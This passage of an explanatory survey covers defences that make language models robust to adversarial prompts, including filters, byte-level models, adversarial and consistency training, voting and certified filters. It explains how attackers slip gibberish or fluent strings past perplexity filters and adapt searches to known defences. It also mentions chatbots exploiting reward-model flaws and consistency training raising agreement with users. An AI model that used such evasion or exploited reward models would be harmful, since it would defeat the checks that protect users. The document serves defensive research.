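and refuses anything above a threshold. Strings built by a gradient search usually have a very high perplexity, but a filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss them. Suppose that ordinary tokens have an average log probability of −3 and gibberish tokens one of −10. Ordinary text then has a perplexity of about 20 and the gibberish one of about 22,000. If an attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens to 280 ordinary ones, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 32. The filter therefore has to check short stretches separately, which makes it more likely to reject harmless typing errors, names or program code.

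A fluent paraphrase can make the model answer wrongly and still pass such a filter at any sensible threshold. The filter measures how likely the wording is, and a careful paraphrase uses ordinary words in an ordinary order. Attackers can also search for fluent text. When He and Glass required their inputs to be probable according to a language model, their hit rate for abusive replies fell only moderately.

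### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model reads text directly as bytes, without a tokenizer, so a misspelling can't change how the text is split into tokens. For example, "ferry" and "feryr" are the same five bytes in a different order. The main drawback is that inputs become longer. If a token averages four bytes, a prompt of 1,000 tokens becomes 4,000 bytes, and standard attention, which compares every position with every other, needs about 16 times as many comparisons.

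Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduce this cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. Their model decides where to divide the text from the entropy of the next byte, a measure of how hard it is to predict:

entropy = − sum over possible bytes of p × log2(p)

After "ferr", a "y" might have a probability of 98%, which gives an entropy of about 0.14 bits if only one other byte is possible. At the start of a new word, the entropy would be 4 bits if 16 bytes were equally likely. Predictable stretches form long patches, so the model spends less computation on them. A typing error can probably still move a patch boundary by making the next byte harder to predict, but the model keeps the bytes themselves.

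Pagnoni and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes. They report that their byte-level design was the first to match token-based models at scale, and that it was significantly more robust.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compares a new byte-level design with a token-based Llama 3.2 model that the same researchers trained. On text in capital letters, the byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% and the Llama model scored 29.6%. The new design also beat an older byte-level model on nearly all types of noise. These are small models, and capital letters are a mild test because they hardly change the text's meaning or legibility for a reader.

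Developers who want to keep a tokenizer can choose one with smaller tokens or change how the tokens are embedded. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to character errors than those with smaller pieces, which split a damaged word more consistently. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the ordinary tokens but builds their embeddings from the bytes they contain. It cites an earlier finding that ByT5, a byte-level model, is more robust to noise and spelling variation.

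None of these designs removes the risk from an attacker who deliberately searches for inputs that cause errors. *HotFlip* rarely failed to fool a classifier that read single characters. Reading text as bytes also offers no obvious protection against paraphrases, which contain no damaged words.

### Training on damaged text

A simpler approach is to add errors to the training text but leave the correct output unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore the errors. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) report in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that such training can make a model robust to noise at a chosen scale, such as single characters or whole words.

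The scale of an error matters because changing a letter makes the tokenizer split the word differently, which disturbs the token sequence far more than removing a word does. Tao and colleagues studied language models and sentence-embedding models. The performance of very different models declined along nearly the same curve when words were missing, but along different curves when there were character errors.

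They attribute the differences mainly to the training objective. Eight embedding models, originally trained in six different ways, responded differently to noise at first. After the same short contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar embeddings, their results fell on a common curve. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on text with missing words will prepare it for typing errors.

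### Adversarial training for a translator

Adversarial training replaces random errors with the most damaging ones the developer can find. Michel and colleagues tested it on their LSTM translators. For a source sentence x, its attacked version x′ and the reference translation y, they trained the model to lower

(1 − α) × loss(y given x) + α × loss(y given x′)

Clean and attacked sentences count equally when α = 0.5, and the model trains only on attacked ones when α = 1. At every training step, the researchers used the gradient to choose three word changes at once instead of searching for them one by one, which kept the training time below twice the normal amount.

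The table gives averages over the French, German and Czech models. The clean score is chrF on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column is the relative loss of translation quality under a character-swap attack.

| Training | Clean score | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.7 | 24.2% |
| Any replacement word, α = 0.5 | 49.3 | 26.2% |
| Any replacement word, α = 1 | 47.0 | 26.0% |
| Character swaps, α = 0.5 | 49.9 | 18.9% |
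| Character swaps, α = 1 | 49.4 | 16.5% |

Training on character swaps reduced the damage by up to a third and barely changed the quality of clean translations. Training on unrestricted replacements did not protect against character swaps. With α = 1, it also lowered the score on clean text by nearly three points, probably because it taught the model wrong translations. If the attack turns "Why do this?" into "Building do this?", the original reference translation no longer matches the sentence, but the model is still trained to produce it.

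The gain may not carry over to models that split words into pieces. These translation models worked with whole words, and the attack always produced a misspelling outside their vocabulary, which they treated as the same "unknown" token. They may therefore have learned to translate around a missing word rather than to recognise a misspelt one. Michel and colleagues compare training with α = 1 to word dropout, which hides words at random. They also measured the protection only against character swaps, the same kind of attack used to train the successful versions.

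### Disturbing a summariser's internal numbers

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, avoid the difficulty of finding real replacement words by changing the numbers inside the model. Their summarisers have a separate reading part, which turns an article into a representation e. During training, the method changes it to

e′ = e + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at e)

where ε sets the size of the change. The model then has to produce the original reference summary from e′.

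The researchers aimed to reduce bias. In one test, they used articles in which people's names had been replaced with ones associated with another country, while all other details stayed the same. They measured how often the summary gave a nationality that contradicted the article. Adversarial training lowered this rate from 5.61% to 1.76% for BART, a summarisation model, and from 0.76% to 0.72% for Flan-T5, which already made few such errors. Adding paraphrased articles to BART's training data lowered its rate only to 3.96%.

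Gupta and colleagues say that the quality of the summaries did not suffer, but ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, fell by 2.1 to 3.7 points across the four comparisons. In the BART nationality test, it fell from 43.5 to 40.0.

The second test, on political slant, is harder to interpret. It adds up scores for emotionally charged words in the summary, so a short or empty summary gets a good, low score. With the largest ε, Flan-T5's neutrality score improved from 3.26 to 0.45, its best result, but ROUGE-1 fell from 44.8 to 14.5. The nationality result is better evidence of robustness, because changing a name perturbs the input and the article still determines the right answer. Neither test involved an attacker searching for inputs that would defeat the trained model.

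### Protection that does not carry over

Tamber and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training methods, using models that score texts. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against their reward models, which score a language model's replies. Each row is a training method and each column is an attack. The first three attacks succeeded if edits to a bad reply raised its score above that of a good one. The last succeeded if adding an irrelevant sentence to a good reply raised its score.

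| Training on | Simple edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
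| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on added sentences almost eliminated that failure, while training on edits reduced it only slightly. For rerankers, which sort search results, training against one attack sometimes made another more successful. Training on simple edits raised the success rate of added sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%, and training on added sentences raised the success rate of gradient-chosen swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

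Combining the methods gave the broadest protection with little loss in performance. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the combined rerankers and document-retrieval models performed slightly better than before. But swaps suggested by a language model still fooled the combined reward model 97% of the time. This is a serious gap because these swaps need no access to the model's gradients.

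Reward models affect text generation indirectly. A chatbot trained with one learns to write whatever scores well, including replies that exploit the reward model's faults. Tamber and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in this way. An automatic judge rated the version trained with the more robust reward model better in about 46% of comparisons and the version trained with the ordinary one better in 40% to 43%. The rest were ties. The improvement was modest, and the experiment did not test whether the chatbot itself became less sensitive to changes in its prompt.

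Other researchers have applied adversarial training directly to text generators. According to Tamber and colleagues, shifting the embeddings during training often made large language models more robust to several kinds of attack, but also somewhat less useful.

### Training on many wordings

Spelling-based training does not address the problem of a model answering two correct wordings of a prompt differently. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training on many prompt templates for the same task. But different wordings can pull the model in different directions. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two templates pushed 57% of the parameters in opposite directions, and averaging the templates' gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

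One of the thesis's two methods, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the numbers in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining gradients and keeps the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the gradients with that sign.

If three templates produce gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 for the same parameter, the ordinary average is 0.2. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.3 and averages the other two to get 0.45. The other method, Prompt-DARE, sets numbers to zero at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

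Sadrieh measured how much the score for a single question varied between templates on tasks that the models had not trained on. Both methods roughly halved this variance in the two small models. The Qwen model also became more accurate than with any rival method, but the Llama model lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared with two models of 8 billion parameters. Training changed only a small set of added weights in these larger models, and this may have caused the failure, rather than their size. The methods also need more memory because they store a separate gradient for each template.

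The thesis also compared simpler methods that change only how the training examples are chosen and grouped. Of these, mixing all the templates at random gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variance.

The variance measure leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every template, because otherwise a consistently wrong model would look robust. But this means that if training turns a question from sometimes right to always wrong, the question drops out of the average and the result improves. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which the ordinary Llama model had been especially unstable. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under all templates for four of them, and for one of those the answer was wrong every time. Judging the method therefore also requires the overall accuracy figures. The thesis tested mostly short answers and did not include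 typing errors.

### Rewarding consistent answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary training grades each answer separately, so it can't penalise a model for answering two equivalent questions differently. They propose adding a term that looks at several answers together:

training score = usual score + λ × average of φ

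Here φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Consistent answers are equivalent when the questions are paraphrases and contradictory when the questions contradict each other, so the proposal does not simply reward a model for ignoring its input.

A model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the right answer to five of nine wordings and the same wrong answer to the other four, 16 of the 36 possible pairs of answers agree, so φ averages −0.56. It rises to 0 whether all nine answers become right or all nine become the same wrong answer. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid contradictions by giving vague, overcautious replies. They therefore want to combine the consistency term with ordinary training for correct and helpful answers. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training made models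 more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion.

Their paper argues for a research programme and offers no new test of whether the combination works. Sadrieh's results give some reason to doubt that it does. One of the rival methods in the thesis penalised a model when its output probabilities differed between templates. It made the Llama models' outputs more consistent on familiar tasks and templates, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. It produced the best results of all methods on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. Tamber and colleagues' paraphrase training also rewarded consistency, and it gave the weakest protection in their comparison.

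### Combining several answers

Without changing the model, a user or service can also ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of nine wordings correctly, and its answers are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if the chance is 40% and the wrong answers agree, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

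The paraphrase experiments suggest that the gains and losses from using several wordings can cancel. When Faghih and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1's result on the original wording with the most common result over all wordings, the model gained about as many correct factual answers as it lost. A vote between the answers themselves might do somewhat better, because wrong answers can differ from one another and split the vote. Letting a model paraphrase the question before answering once takes less computation, but it mostly made models attempt more questions, which produced more right and more wrong answers.

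Nine answers take about nine times as much computation as one, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. Sadrieh notes that the user has to repeat this extra work for every question and that the sensitivity returns as soon as the voting stops. Voting is also hard to apply to translations or summaries, since two good ones rarely match word for word.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

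A defence can look strong when researchers test it only against attacks that weren't adapted to it. For example, a program that deletes a random word from each prompt would stop many gibberish strings, which usually fail after losing a single token. An attacker who knew about the program could test each candidate string on many prompts with a word missing and keep the one that worked most often. The search for universal strings already averages over different inputs in a similar way. An attacker who knows that a filter measures perplexity can add perplexity to the quantity the search minimises.

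A test must also give the attacker enough attempts. Tamber and colleagues tried 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total, and warn that smaller searches made their models look more robust than they were. Combined training raised the average number of steps simple edits needed to fool the reward model from 98 to 276, with failed attacks counted as 512. A test that stopped early would have recorded many of the slower successful attacks as failures.

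Success against random noise is even weaker evidence that a defence will stop an attacker. If a defence corrects nine of the ten harmful edits to a question, random edits will cause failures a tenth as often, but an attacker who can try every edit will still find the one it misses.

### What a certificate would guarantee

Tests can only show that the attempted attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a specified kind can cause a specified failure. The Lipschitz bounds described earlier can provide a certificate in principle, but for language models that perform well they are far too loose to certify robustness to a changed word.

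Voting can provide a more useful guarantee for short answers. Suppose a system answers the question "When does the ferry leave?" nine times, each time using a different document. Seven answers are "nine o'clock" and two are "ten o'clock". An attacker who rewrites any two documents can change at most two votes, so "nine o'clock" still wins by at least five to four. The proof assumes that the system always gives the same answer for an unchanged document, which rounding errors can prevent. The guaranteed answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover questions that require information from two documents.

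A filter for harmful requests can have a similar guarantee against added text. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a request. The filter checks the whole text, then checks it again after removing the last word, the last two words and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter's classifier recognises that request as harmful, the filter will reject the text whatever words were added. This method requires 21 checks instead of one and causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, the filter will reject 19% of them.

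This guarantee covers only the decision to block a request, not the quality or safety of the text that the model writes if the request passes. It also doesn't apply if the attacker inserts words in the middle of the request or rewrites it, because removing words from the end then never recovers the original.
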